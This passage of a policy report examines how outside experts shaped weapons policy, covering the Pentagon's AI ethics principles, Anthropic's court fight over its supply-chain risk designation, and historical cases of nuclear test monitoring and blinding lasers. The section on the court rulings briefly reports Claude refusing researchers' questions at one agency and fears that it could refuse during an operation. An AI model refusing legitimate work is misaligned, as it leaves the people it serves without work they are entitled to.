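Over the next few years the Pentagon turned the principles into more detailed guidance. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, reaffirmed them in May 2021. That November the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, published questions based on them for its contractors. The Pentagon issued an implementation plan in June 2022, and in January 2023 the revised Directive 3000.09 required AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles. Later that year the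 Pentagon released a toolkit for project teams. These documents gave reviewers grounds to question a design, but the Pentagon is not publicly known to have altered or cancelled a system because of them.

### The merger and the principles' present status

No statute required the Pentagon to keep the Defense Innovation Board. In early 2021 the new defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, dismissed the members of dozens of Pentagon advisory boards, including this one, after the outgoing administration had made a rush of late appointments. The board later resumed work with new members.

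On 29 January 2026 Hegseth ordered its merger with the much older Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The War Department (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, said the change would end an era of "indecisive overlapping groups". The order was subject to the new board's formal establishment through the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

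Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* reports that the new board has experts on autonomy, testing and advanced neural networks. It may therefore be better qualified than the old one to judge military AI. But the announcement did not make clear whether it would hold public meetings, as the Defense Innovation Board had, or meet privately, as the Defense Science Board did. A Pentagon spokesperson did not answer the question.

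The Pentagon's AI strategy, released that same month, doesn't mention the five principles. Within 180 days, it requires the department to add wording that allows "any lawful use" to its contracts for AI services. Defense One also reports that the Pentagon had replaced several of its top military lawyers and cut its inspector general's office, leaving fewer people to question what counted as lawful.

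The Pentagon has not publicly announced that it has repealed the principles. They probably remain policy officially, but the new strategy gives programme managers little encouragement to apply them. The rewrite of Directive 3000.09 that Trump ordered may matter more, because the 2023 version required autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles.

### Did the board change what the Pentagon did?

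The Pentagon might well have written some principles without the board. In the defence act for 2019, Congress told a senior official to develop ethical and legal policies for AI, and in its 2018 AI strategy the department promised guiding principles. But Congress passed the act, and the department published a summary of the strategy, after the Google protest, so neither document is evidence of what officials intended before the protest.

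The evidence for the board's influence on the text is much better. All five headings and most of the ideas went from its proposal into official policy within four months, and officials were unlikely to have produced the same list on their own. The text was probably also more credible than one the Pentagon could have written itself, because the board's round tables had included critics.

The protesting engineers affected the timing of the study, which Mattis requested soon after they had withheld skills the Pentagon needed. They didn't stop Maven, which continued with other suppliers. They had enough leverage to obtain a statement of principles, a far smaller concession than giving up the project would have been.

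There is good evidence that the board influenced policy language, but its effect on fielded systems is unknown. To find out whether the board's work changed how any weapon behaves, an investigator would need design papers from before and after February 2020 and evidence that a team made a change to satisfy one of the principles. The Pentagon has published neither.

The administration faced few consequences when it lost interest in the principles and left them out of its strategy. No law required the Pentagon to mention them, and no ally is publicly known to have withheld cooperation over the omission, although NATO had adopted a similar set in 2021. The Pentagon also no longer depended on Google's engineers as it had in 2018. Several companies now sold comparable models, and Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

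### A commission that drafted laws

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI through the defence act for 2019. Congressional committee leaders chose 12 of its 15 members. The Pentagon could not close the commission before it reported or stop it from taking its ideas to Congress. The commission also drafted legislative text that a sympathetic legislator could put straight into a bill.

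Congress enacted several of the commission's proposals while the commission was still working. The defence act for 2021 made the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report to the deputy secretary of defence instead of the chief information officer, and gave the center limited power to buy technology. It allowed the Pentagon to form a senior steering committee on emerging technology. It also set up a task force to plan shared computing resources for AI researchers, which led to a pilot scheme in 2024. The act for 2022 required the Pentagon to set measurable goals for its use of AI.

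Other proposals failed, including the commission's proposed academy to train technologists for government service, which Congress did not create. Some successes were short-lived. In 2022 the Pentagon folded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into a new office, little more than a year after Congress had strengthened it.

Most of the enacted proposals helped the military adopt AI faster, which many legislators already wanted. The commission deserves some credit for the details, but its record is little evidence of whether Congress would have enacted a limit that the Pentagon opposed. The commission closed in October 2021, as the law provided, so it could not press for the rest of its proposals.

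### The testing office's legal bar

The Pentagon's operational testing office is a useful comparison because it has a stronger legal position than any advisory board, although it is not an outside expert body. Its director works inside the department but is nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Under federal law, the Pentagon can't take a major weapons programme into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The report must also reach the defence committees in Congress.

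The Pentagon approved full production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, more than four years later than planned, largely because a delayed simulator held up the final tests. By then the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft under what the law calls low-rate production. The bar on full production delayed a formal decision and kept the tests on the agenda, but it didn't keep the aircraft out of service.

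Targeting software may avoid the bar altogether. The Pentagon has a separate route for buying software, and programmes that use it don't normally count as major weapons programmes, whatever they cost.

The law protects the office's report better than it protects the staff who write it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. The office still had to report, but it had fewer people to check the services' test plans and question their results.

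A former senior defence official told Defense One that the cut was not a problem in itself, because the armed services do the initial testing and have a strong interest in software that won't harm their own people. That is a fair point about a drone that might crash into its operator, but it is less reassuring about software that misidentifies a school, because the people at risk are not the service's own. The same official thought the Pentagon was right to cut waste from testing but was probably doing it "in the dumbest way possible".

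### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Unlike any advisory board, Anthropic had a product it could withhold. The Pentagon began using its Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, saying Claude wasn't ready for safe use in either. The Pentagon replied that it, not a private company, must decide which uses were safe. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarises both positions.

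On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

Anthropic won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim". She found that the first law did not allow the designation and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

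Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September, when a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the Washington case covers "any person", whereas the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The majority therefore thought the Pentagon didn't need to show hostile intent. It agreed that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that people would die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case also required malicious intent.

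Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the ruling. The law firm notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited. The firm asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection could now count as a supply chain risk.

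Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been made public by 4 December. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts, but the California injunction still blocks the broader ban.

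Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, before the courts had finished. It chose to change suppliers during a year of war rather than accept the two limits. Google's withdrawal in 2018 had led to an ethics study, but Anthropic's refusal led to an attempt to drive the company out of government work. The change of administration partly explains the difference, as does the larger number of companies able to take over.

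Other suppliers still claim to have limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". If the limits work as described, the Pentagon may object less to limits than to a supplier claiming the final say. Outsiders can't check whether the limits work without the contracts and some evidence of how the military applies them.

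A supplier isn't an independent expert, even when its engineers are right. It has sales and a reputation to protect, and it may refuse a use to avoid liability or keep its own staff happy. It knows its own model well but may know little about a rival's model or the intelligence database that feeds it. The limits it sets apply only to its own product, so the Pentagon can avoid them by buying another. Its advice also comes with a contract term, so officials can't accept the advice without giving up some control.

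The appeals court drew a similar distinction, holding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company had spoken publicly about safety. A professor who published the same warning would have no contract term to refuse, so she would probably face less legal risk than Anthropic did, but she would also have nothing to withhold from the Pentagon.

### How easily Britain changes its committees

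Britain closed one defence science committee in November 2025 without a comparable fight. The Scientific Advisory Committee on the Medical Implications of Less-Lethal Weapons had advised on the injuries that weapons such as Tasers can cause. Ministers approved the closure through a write-round (a decision agreed by correspondence), according to Langford's *UK confirms closure of less lethal weapons advisory body*. The defence minister Luke Pollard gave no date for publishing the outcome of the wider review that led to the closure.

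The decision to close the committee was defensible. In a written answer republished by Parallel Parliament, the ministry said that it no longer needed the committee, whose recent advice had mostly concerned police equipment. A new expert committee under the Home Office took over the work. The case is therefore poor evidence that ministers wanted to silence critics, but it shows how easily they could close the committee.

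The defence ministry also reclassified two advisory public bodies as departmental expert committees. One gives medical advice on compensation for injured service personnel, and the other advises on nuclear weapons research. According to UK Parliament records, both kept their remit, secretariat and members. Their work may not change, but officials can generally reorganise a committee within a department more easily without public attention.

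The same government-wide review also led to the reclassification of four food safety committees, according to Parallel Parliament's *Food Standards Agency* (2026), so the policy was not aimed at defence. The Defence Scientific Advisory Council had set an earlier precedent within defence when it became an expert committee in October 2016.

The number of British advisory bodies with formal public status fell by well over 90% between 1979 and 2020, according to the Institute for Government. That figure exaggerates the loss of advice, because a reclassified body leaves the count even if it keeps meeting. The UK government's *Functional Review of Bodies Providing Expert Advice to Government* records that 141 such bodies remained in 2016, nearly a third of all public bodies.

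Ministers normally need new legislation to abolish a body that Parliament created by statute. They have to defend the decision in a debate and win a vote, which gives the body's supporters time to object. The British AI ethics panel had no such protection. But the cut to the American testing office shows that a government can still weaken a statutory body if the law doesn't protect its staff or budget.

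### Must elected governments be free to overrule experts?

The main argument against giving experts more power is democratic. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Decisions about weapons involve choices between values, such as how much risk to accept for a country's own soldiers in order to spare foreign civilians.
2. In a democracy, the people who make those choices should answer to voters.
3. Ministers and legislators answer to voters, but appointed experts don't.
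4. If a government can't overrule its experts, the experts make part of the choice.
5. An elected government must therefore be free to overrule them.

An engineer can estimate how often a program will mistake a bus for a missile launcher, but her training doesn't qualify her to decide how many such mistakes a country should accept to win a battle sooner. Some questions are almost entirely technical, though, and a minister who rejects a measured error rate because he dislikes it isn't making a choice between values.

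The third step is weaker in secret programmes. Voters can't hold a minister responsible for rejecting advice they never hear about, and unelected officials make many of the decisions about targeting software. When the British government announced its committee changes, it spoke of accountability and said the changes would bring policy oversight back under ministerial control. But more control makes a minister easier to blame only if outsiders can find out what the minister decided.

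The fourth step applies to a veto but not to ordinary advice. The Defense Innovation Board left the Pentagon solely responsible for deciding what to do with its recommendations. Even a legal bar can be democratic if elected legislators imposed it and can repeal it. For example, the Pentagon waits for a testing report because Congress, rather than the testers, requires it to.

The argument has more force against a supplier's limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, criticised the California ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that it gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. He also accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. On that view, Anthropic was entitled to withdraw, but not to remain inside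 a military system and decide what the system could do. Anthropic's defenders can reply that both sides normally negotiate a contract's terms, and that the government could have bought elsewhere without trying to bar contractors from dealing with the company.

A duty to give reasons answers most of the democratic objection. Suppose a panel finds that a targeting tool too often fails to detect civilians at dusk and recommends daytime use only. The minister can still approve night attacks, but she must say whether she thinks the panel's figures are wrong, has another safeguard, or accepts the extra risk for military reasons. The decision remains hers, and legislators can judge her reasons. The second step of the democratic argument supports this duty, because voters can't hold a minister to account for a choice they don't know she made.

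The duty limits ministers' freedom by making it embarrassing to reject advice, which is how it creates leverage. Ministers could object to this, but in a democracy they have no right to be spared embarrassment over decisions they can't defend.

Secrecy and urgency can make it hard for a minister to explain publicly why she ignored or closed an expert body. A public explanation might reveal to an enemy that a sensor fails at dusk. The minister could give her full reasons to a legislative committee with security clearances and publish a shorter version that leaves out the weakness. In an emergency, she could act first and explain within a fixed period. Both arrangements weaken public scrutiny, and a committee controlled by her own party may not question her closely, but they leave a record that later investigators can use.

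A government could also avoid giving reasons by closing the body it would have to answer. A duty to respond therefore needs a rule on closure. For example, ministers could be required to give the legislature their reasons and wait 60 days before abolishing a panel or ending its contract. Legislators could then object before the experts dispersed. When the Pentagon ended JASON's contract in 2019, Congress stepped in only afterwards, and the group survived in the meantime because another agency paid for it.

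## Two cases in which outside experts changed weapons policy: nuclear testing and blinding lasers

The Defense Innovation Board changed the Pentagon's language, but outsiders cannot name a weapon that it altered. Two older cases offer better evidence of expert influence. In 1986, after decades of argument over whether a state could hide a nuclear test, American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. In 1995 the Pentagon made the US Army cancel a laser weapon ordered five weeks earlier. Both governments also had their own reasons to act, so it is hard to tell how much the experts contributed.

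### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which shakes the ground sideways much more. In both cases, distant seismometers record compression waves first, then shear waves, then slower waves that travel along the surface. If an earthquake and an explosion produce compression waves of the same size, the explosion normally produces much weaker surface waves.

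Seismologists can also tell explosions from earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion should first push the ground away from it at every station, while an earthquake pushes at some stations and pulls at others. Depth can rule out a bomb too, because nobody can bury one 50 kilometres down.

These methods work well for large explosions but less well for small ones, whose fainter waves disappear into the background noise. At Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, the magnitude *m* of an explosion in hard rock depends on its yield *Y* in kilotons roughly as follows:

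*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*.

A one-kiloton test would register at about magnitude 4.5. A state could try to muffle it by setting it off in a large cavity, where the gas presses on the walls too gently to crush the rock. In 1966 American scientists tried this with a small nuclear device in a Mississippi salt dome and recorded a signal about 70 times weaker than normal. That reduction would lower the magnitude by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.85, so the one-kiloton test would register at about 2.6. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so someone looking for the muffled test would have to sort through about 70 times as many natural events.

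Sceptics replied that to muffle even a one-kiloton explosion, a state that wanted to cheat would have to dig a cavity roughly 50 metres across, hide the excavated rock from satellites and keep radioactive gas from leaking out. Experts could estimate how hard this would be, but they couldn't decide how large a hidden test a government should be willing to risk missing.

Governments had tried to settle the technical questions first. At a conference of experts in Geneva in July 1958, the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). Within months, new American test data suggested that the experts had been too optimistic about small explosions. Richards and Zavales conclude in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that all the most important technical issues had become apparent by 1963. That year the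 United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal. The United States had wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year to check suspicious events, and the Soviet Union had offered no more than three.

### Twenty years of trials in Geneva

On 22 July 1976, after a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva created a Group of Scientific Experts. Governments appointed the members, most of whom were seismologists. The group had to work out how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events, but the decision whether to ban tests stayed with the diplomats. According to Husebye and Ringdal (1978), the group met five times and delivered a report on 9 March 1978 with specific recommendations for a global system.

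The conference gave the group a new mandate on 7 August 1979, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter Dated 9 March 1984 from the Chairman* (1984), which forwarded the group's third report. The group then tested its ideas in a first large trial in late 1984, in which stations around the world sent in short summaries of the arrival time and strength of waves. In a second trial, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings, which let analysts in other countries check the measurements. The third trial began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, according to Ringdal (1996), with a single centre that processed data as they arrived.

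The trials dealt with dull but necessary problems, such as incompatible data formats and stations that reported late. Because the group had worked on these problems for so long, the diplomats who began negotiating a complete test ban in January 1994 had a working prototype to copy. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of September 1996 provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. Ringdal credits the group with developing and testing the system's basic principles. He took part in the work, but the sequence of reports and trials supports his account.

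The group had much less effect on whether governments stopped testing. It met throughout the 1980s while both superpowers kept testing, and it could not make either of them negotiate. The treaty still has not entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

### American instruments near Semipalatinsk

The second group of seismologists had no intergovernmental mandate. On 28 May 1986 in Moscow, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental organisation, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Americans would run three stations near Semipalatinsk, and Soviet scientists would have three near the American test site in Nevada. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who negotiated the agreement, wrote that the aim was to show that seismologists could verify a test ban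 from inside a country (Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*).

Researchers from three American universities worked quickly and had the first station running on 9 July, according to their report *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. Stations this close could pick up high-frequency waves, which help identify small explosions but fade over long distances.

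At first there were no Soviet tests to record, because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had halted testing in August 1985. The halt was still in force in the summer of 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*. After testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during Soviet nuclear explosions. They could still measure earthquakes, background noise and how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which help determine the smallest test a network could detect. In September 1987 the two teams set off three chemical explosions to check this directly. Soviet officials then expressed interest in keeping the three stations and adding five more, at distances of over 1,000 kilometres, Physics Today reported.

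The project suited the Soviet government. A leading Soviet scientist told reporters that Moscow had approved it to convince sceptics that monitoring could verify a ban (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The Communist Party instructed its propaganda department to promote the project with an interview in *Pravda* and television pictures from a seismic station. An American participant said he strongly suspected that Soviet motives weren't purely scientific, but thought the experiments worthwhile anyway (Los Angeles Times, *Seismology Experts*).

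The Reagan administration was less welcoming, and in October 1986 it refused to let the Soviet scientists visit the sites planned for their stations in the United States because they didn't represent their government, the Los Angeles Times reported. Congress was more open to a ban, and in August the House of Representatives had voted to cut off money for most tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint and accepted monitoring. House leaders dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

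The two governments did something similar themselves in August and September 1988, when each sent a team to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In 1990 they signed verification rules for two treaties from the 1970s that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons. Congress restricted American testing in 1992, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since September of that year.

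### Did the scientists or the leaders decide?

*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the Cornell political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the best-known case for the scientists' influence. It argues that networks of scientists and physicians from both blocs changed Soviet policy on arms control. Power in Moscow was so concentrated that outsiders seldom reached the people who held it, but an adviser who did could change policy quickly. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who represented the Soviet Academy in the 1986 agreement, had that kind of access to Gorbachev. Outsiders could get a hearing more easily in Washington, but more people there could block a proposal.

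A Physics Today review of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* described the book's argument as powerful and noted that officials in both countries had tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. Many other observers think the activists had negligible influence and credit Reagan with ending the Cold War. In a forum run by ISSF, a network of international security scholars, Evangelista has since acknowledged that more recent research gives a much fuller account of the Soviet side than he could.

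The timing suggests that political leaders, rather than scientists, drove the largest decision, because Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests almost ten months before the NRDC signed any agreement. Soviet negotiators had also accepted seismic stations on their territory in principle during talks with the United States and Britain in the late 1970s, so that concession did not originate with the scientists. In Washington, proof that seismologists could detect cheating did not address the administration's other main objection, that it needed tests to keep its own weapons reliable. JASON's 1995 study helped to answer that objection.

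The scientists deserve more credit for the monitoring stations themselves. Neither government was planning to put American instruments beside Semipalatinsk in the summer of 1986. Velikhov said the project was non-governmental because Washington had not proposed doing it jointly, according to *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a newspaper report from that July. Without Cochran and Velikhov, the project probably wouldn't have happened that year. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) describes doubts about monitoring as both a cause of mistrust and a pretext for delay. The project made that pretext harder to use, although governments that didn't want a test ban could find another.

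It is less certain whether the project led to the official measurements of 1988. Moscow approved it shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification, according to *It's Encouraging*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times editorial. The project may have encouraged those talks, but Soviet leaders who already wanted talks would also have had a reason to approve the project.

### The Red Cross turns lasers into a medical question

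Armies have used lasers since the 1960s to measure distances and guide bombs. In the 1970s, American companies began to develop lasers that would attack enemy sensors and could also burn people's eyes. At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland tried to have the use of such weapons against people declared illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck, who was a lawyer at the ICRC and worked on the campaign for a ban, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments showed little interest because they thought the weapons were science fiction.

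The ICRC found evidence in military journals that the weapons were real, and convened four meetings of experts:

| Date | Who met | What they examined |
|---|---|---|
| 19–21 June 1989 | Laser engineers, soldiers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers | Whether armies were likely to build such weapons and whether they would blind |
| 31 May–1 June 1990 | Specialists in lasers and the eye | Technical and medical effects |
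| 5–7 November 1990 | Doctors, surgeons and psychiatrists | How blindness compares with other war injuries |
| 9–11 April 1991 | 37 officials from 22 countries and six of the scientists | Whether the law already forbade blinding, and whether to write a new rule |

The medical evidence was fairly simple. The lens of the eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back, and the beam can destroy part of it in a fraction of a second. Surgeons can't repair the damage. Binoculars increase the damage because they gather more light. Goggles offer limited protection because a weapon can emit several wavelengths at once (Peters, 1996, *Blinding Laser Weapons*). A beam that only dazzles a soldier at one distance will blind him if he is closer.

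The third meeting dealt with an objection from American military lawyers and others that it is better to be blinded than killed. The psychiatrists and surgeons described severe depression and a loss of independence that few other wounds cause. The comparison with death was also misleading, because an army that had blinded its enemies could still shoot them. The officials at the fourth meeting disagreed about whether the law already banned blinding, but the great majority of those present favoured a new rule.

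The ICRC could not require governments to attend these meetings or respond to the findings. It published the full reports in 1993 and sent them to every state. In 1994 it published an eight-page brochure that compared lasers with the poison gas of the First World War. Rosert and Sauer (2020) note in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that the ICRC relied on expertise to persuade governments and did not publicly shame them.

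### Five weeks in 1995

At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban and only the United States opposed any new protocol. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties a protocol would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. By October the United States had accepted a ban and cancelled its most advanced portable laser weapon.

| Date in 1995 | Event |
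|---|---|
| May | Human Rights Watch publishes details of ten American laser weapon programmes |
| 31 July | 51 members of Congress ask the Pentagon to prohibit deliberate blinding |
| 31 August | The Army signs a production contract for the Laser Countermeasure System |
| 1 September | William Perry, the defence secretary, prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind permanently |
| 25 September | The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) opens in Vienna |
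| 5 October | The Pentagon orders the Army to end the laser programme |
| 13 October | The conference adopts the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons |

The Laser Countermeasure System was a rifle-mounted laser. The Army described it as a device for finding and disabling enemy optics, but also said it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) puts the August contract at $16.8 million for 50 working units and 25 for training, as part of a $275 million plan for about 2,500 units. Arkin's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995) gives a smaller first order of 20 units for $12 million.

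The campaigners' information came partly from the Army. Arkin reports that Human Rights Watch had obtained a 1994 Army legal review of the weapon under the Freedom of Information Act. The campaigners were also helped by an advertisement from Norinco, China's state arms company, for a laser that could injure an enemy's eyes. It convinced doubtful officials that such weapons would soon spread.

The counterfactual evidence is good. The contract shows what the Army intended on 31 August, and the cancellation order shows that the Pentagon stopped it. The cancellation went further than Perry's new policy required. Human Rights Watch thought he had worded the policy to let every existing programme continue, because it covered only weapons designed to blind people who weren't looking through optics. Perry's spokesman said he wanted the United States to take a leading role by giving up lasers meant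 to blind people.

It is harder to say which outsiders changed his mind. Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, press coverage and ICRC contacts with prompting the Pentagon's review, and also stresses the letters from Congress. She and Peters, a consultant to Human Rights Watch, had an interest in seeing the campaign as effective. The Pentagon's internal papers from that summer would show whether the medical findings mattered or whether officials mainly feared bad publicity in Vienna.

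### An eye specialist and the wording of the protocol

The experts' influence on the treaty text is easier to trace. The United States wanted to ban only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. France took this to mean lasers with no other purpose, a reading that would have exempted any weapon that could also attack a sensor. The ICRC urged the delegates to make the meaning explicit, and the final text covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

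Before the main negotiating session on 3 October, the ICRC brought Professor Marshall, a leading specialist in laser injuries, to Vienna. Delegates were planning to define blindness by sharpness of vision, as the World Health Organization did. Marshall told them that this measure suited cataracts, which blur sight, but not lasers, which destroy patches of the retina. He recommended describing what the victim could no longer do. The delegates added similar wording, defining blindness as irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision, but they also kept a numerical threshold for sharpness of vision, which one delegation said its weapons designers needed.

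The protocol bans the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons but not their production, partly because several states argued that a production ban would need inspections. It also exempts blinding as a side effect of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. Campaigners objected that a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person using them without damaging the binoculars.

In a memorandum of 1 November 1995, an Army lawyer argued that the protocol prohibited only mass blinding, not the blinding of individual soldiers. Perry rejected that reading in a letter to Congress in May 1996. By the time the protocol came into force on 30 July 1998, the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes, but some others appeared to be returning as "dazzlers", according to Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998).

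### Did armies want the weapon?

Many people think the ban on blinding lasers succeeded because armies hardly needed them. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon policy official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Human Rights Watch itself concluded from interviews that the weapons had very limited military use. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on them over two decades without fully fielding one. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in Lawfare in 2015 that the weapons were not uniquely effective, since a laser that dazzles temporarily can often do the same job. SIPRI agrees that they were of limited use but still calls the protocol an important achievement.

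The United States also stood to gain from a ban, because discouraging Norinco's customers would protect American soldiers. US troops relied heavily on binoculars, rangefinders and sights, and the Marine Corps had warned that enemy lasers could blind people using this equipment.

Diplomats had called the same conference mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, which were already maiming civilians and faced a much larger public campaign than blinding lasers did. The laser protocol passed, but the landmine talks in Vienna broke down. Many armies considered landmines useful. Public pressure and Red Cross support were evidently not enough when armies valued the weapon.

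But low military value doesn't explain the timing. The Army ordered the weapon on 31 August and the Pentagon stopped it on 5 October, though its usefulness hadn't changed in between. In 1994 a general at the Army's infantry school was still urging colleagues to keep developing lasers. Without the campaign, the Army would probably have received at least its first batch. The weapon's low value made it easy to give up, and the campaigners gave Perry a reason to do so before it reached the troops.

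### The four conditions, and what military AI lacks

| Condition | Group of Scientific Experts | 1986 seismic project | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Strong: written terms and regular reports to the Geneva conference | Weak: a private agreement for one year, with Soviet approval | Weak: the ICRC and Human Rights Watch started their own inquiries |
| Access | Medium: data that states chose to share | Medium: their own instruments near the site, but switched off during nuclear tests | Medium: published research, medical specialists and a released Army review |
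| Standing | Strong: experts appointed by governments on both sides | Mixed: strong in Moscow, weak in the White House | Strong: the ICRC and leading eye specialists |
| Cost of refusal | Weak: no penalty for continuing to test | Medium in Moscow, which wanted the publicity; weak in Washington | Medium: pressure from Congress and possible isolation in Vienna |
| Main result | The design of the treaty's seismic network | Foreign monitoring stations near a secret test site | A cancelled weapon and a treaty |

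These scores are rough, but they suggest that a formal mandate is not necessary. The body with the strongest mandate influenced a monitoring system. The laser campaigners helped to stop a weapon they had no right to examine, and they did not need security clearances because anyone could study how a beam damages an eye. The consequences of refusing may not have to be severe if the government has little to lose by agreeing.

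Military AI programmes are harder to monitor from outside than nuclear tests. An explosion sends waves through the earth that foreign stations can record, whatever the government says. An army can install new targeting software without producing a signal that outsiders can detect. The damage from a strike may not reveal whether the software was used either, as at Barisha. The laser protocol shows that states can agree to a ban without a way to detect cheating, but in that case they had little reason to cheat.

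Lasers designed to blind were also a narrow class of weapon. Negotiators could ban them without banning laser rangefinders, although even this took difficult drafting and left a loophole for lasers used against optical equipment. AI is harder to separate in this way because the same image recognition program can sort photographs, warn of an ambush or guide a missile. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* argues that the laser ban is nevertheless a model for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer are more doubtful. They point out that people can easily imagine going blind, whereas autonomy is an abstract property of many different machines and less clearly breaks the basic rules of war.

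Most military AI is useful to armed forces, as commanders' demand for Maven shows. An expert who asks for a broad ban is therefore in a position more like that of the landmine campaigners in Vienna than that of the campaigners against blinding lasers. A ban has better prospects if it covers a narrow use that few generals want, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. That may be one reason why Biden and Xi could agree in 2024 that humans should control that decision.

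Some features of these cases also apply to military AI. Experts with access to a program, or a close copy, can measure how often it misidentifies a bus, much as eye doctors could measure damage to a retina. Governments also fear that rivals and armed groups will acquire the same tools. But the chance to act before the weapon exists has partly passed, because armies already have autonomous weapons such as Harpy.

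States could copy the Geneva seismologists' method without first agreeing on a ban. Their military test teams could run trials on a shared set of synthetic images, compare how they count errors, and see where their results differ, without revealing any system in service. This might take a long time to produce results, as the seismologists' Group of Scientific Experts worked for more than 17 years before treaty negotiations began.

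## International forums that write rules for military AI

The seismologists in Geneva reported to a standing conference of states, while experts on military AI can take their advice to several forums, including the CCW talks in the same city, the UN General Assembly in New York and a series of summits that began in 2023. States agree on texts in these forums, but the forums cannot order an army to change its software. Outsiders who want to influence a programme this way have to get an idea into a text and then hope that armies follow it.

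### Who speaks and who decides in the CCW

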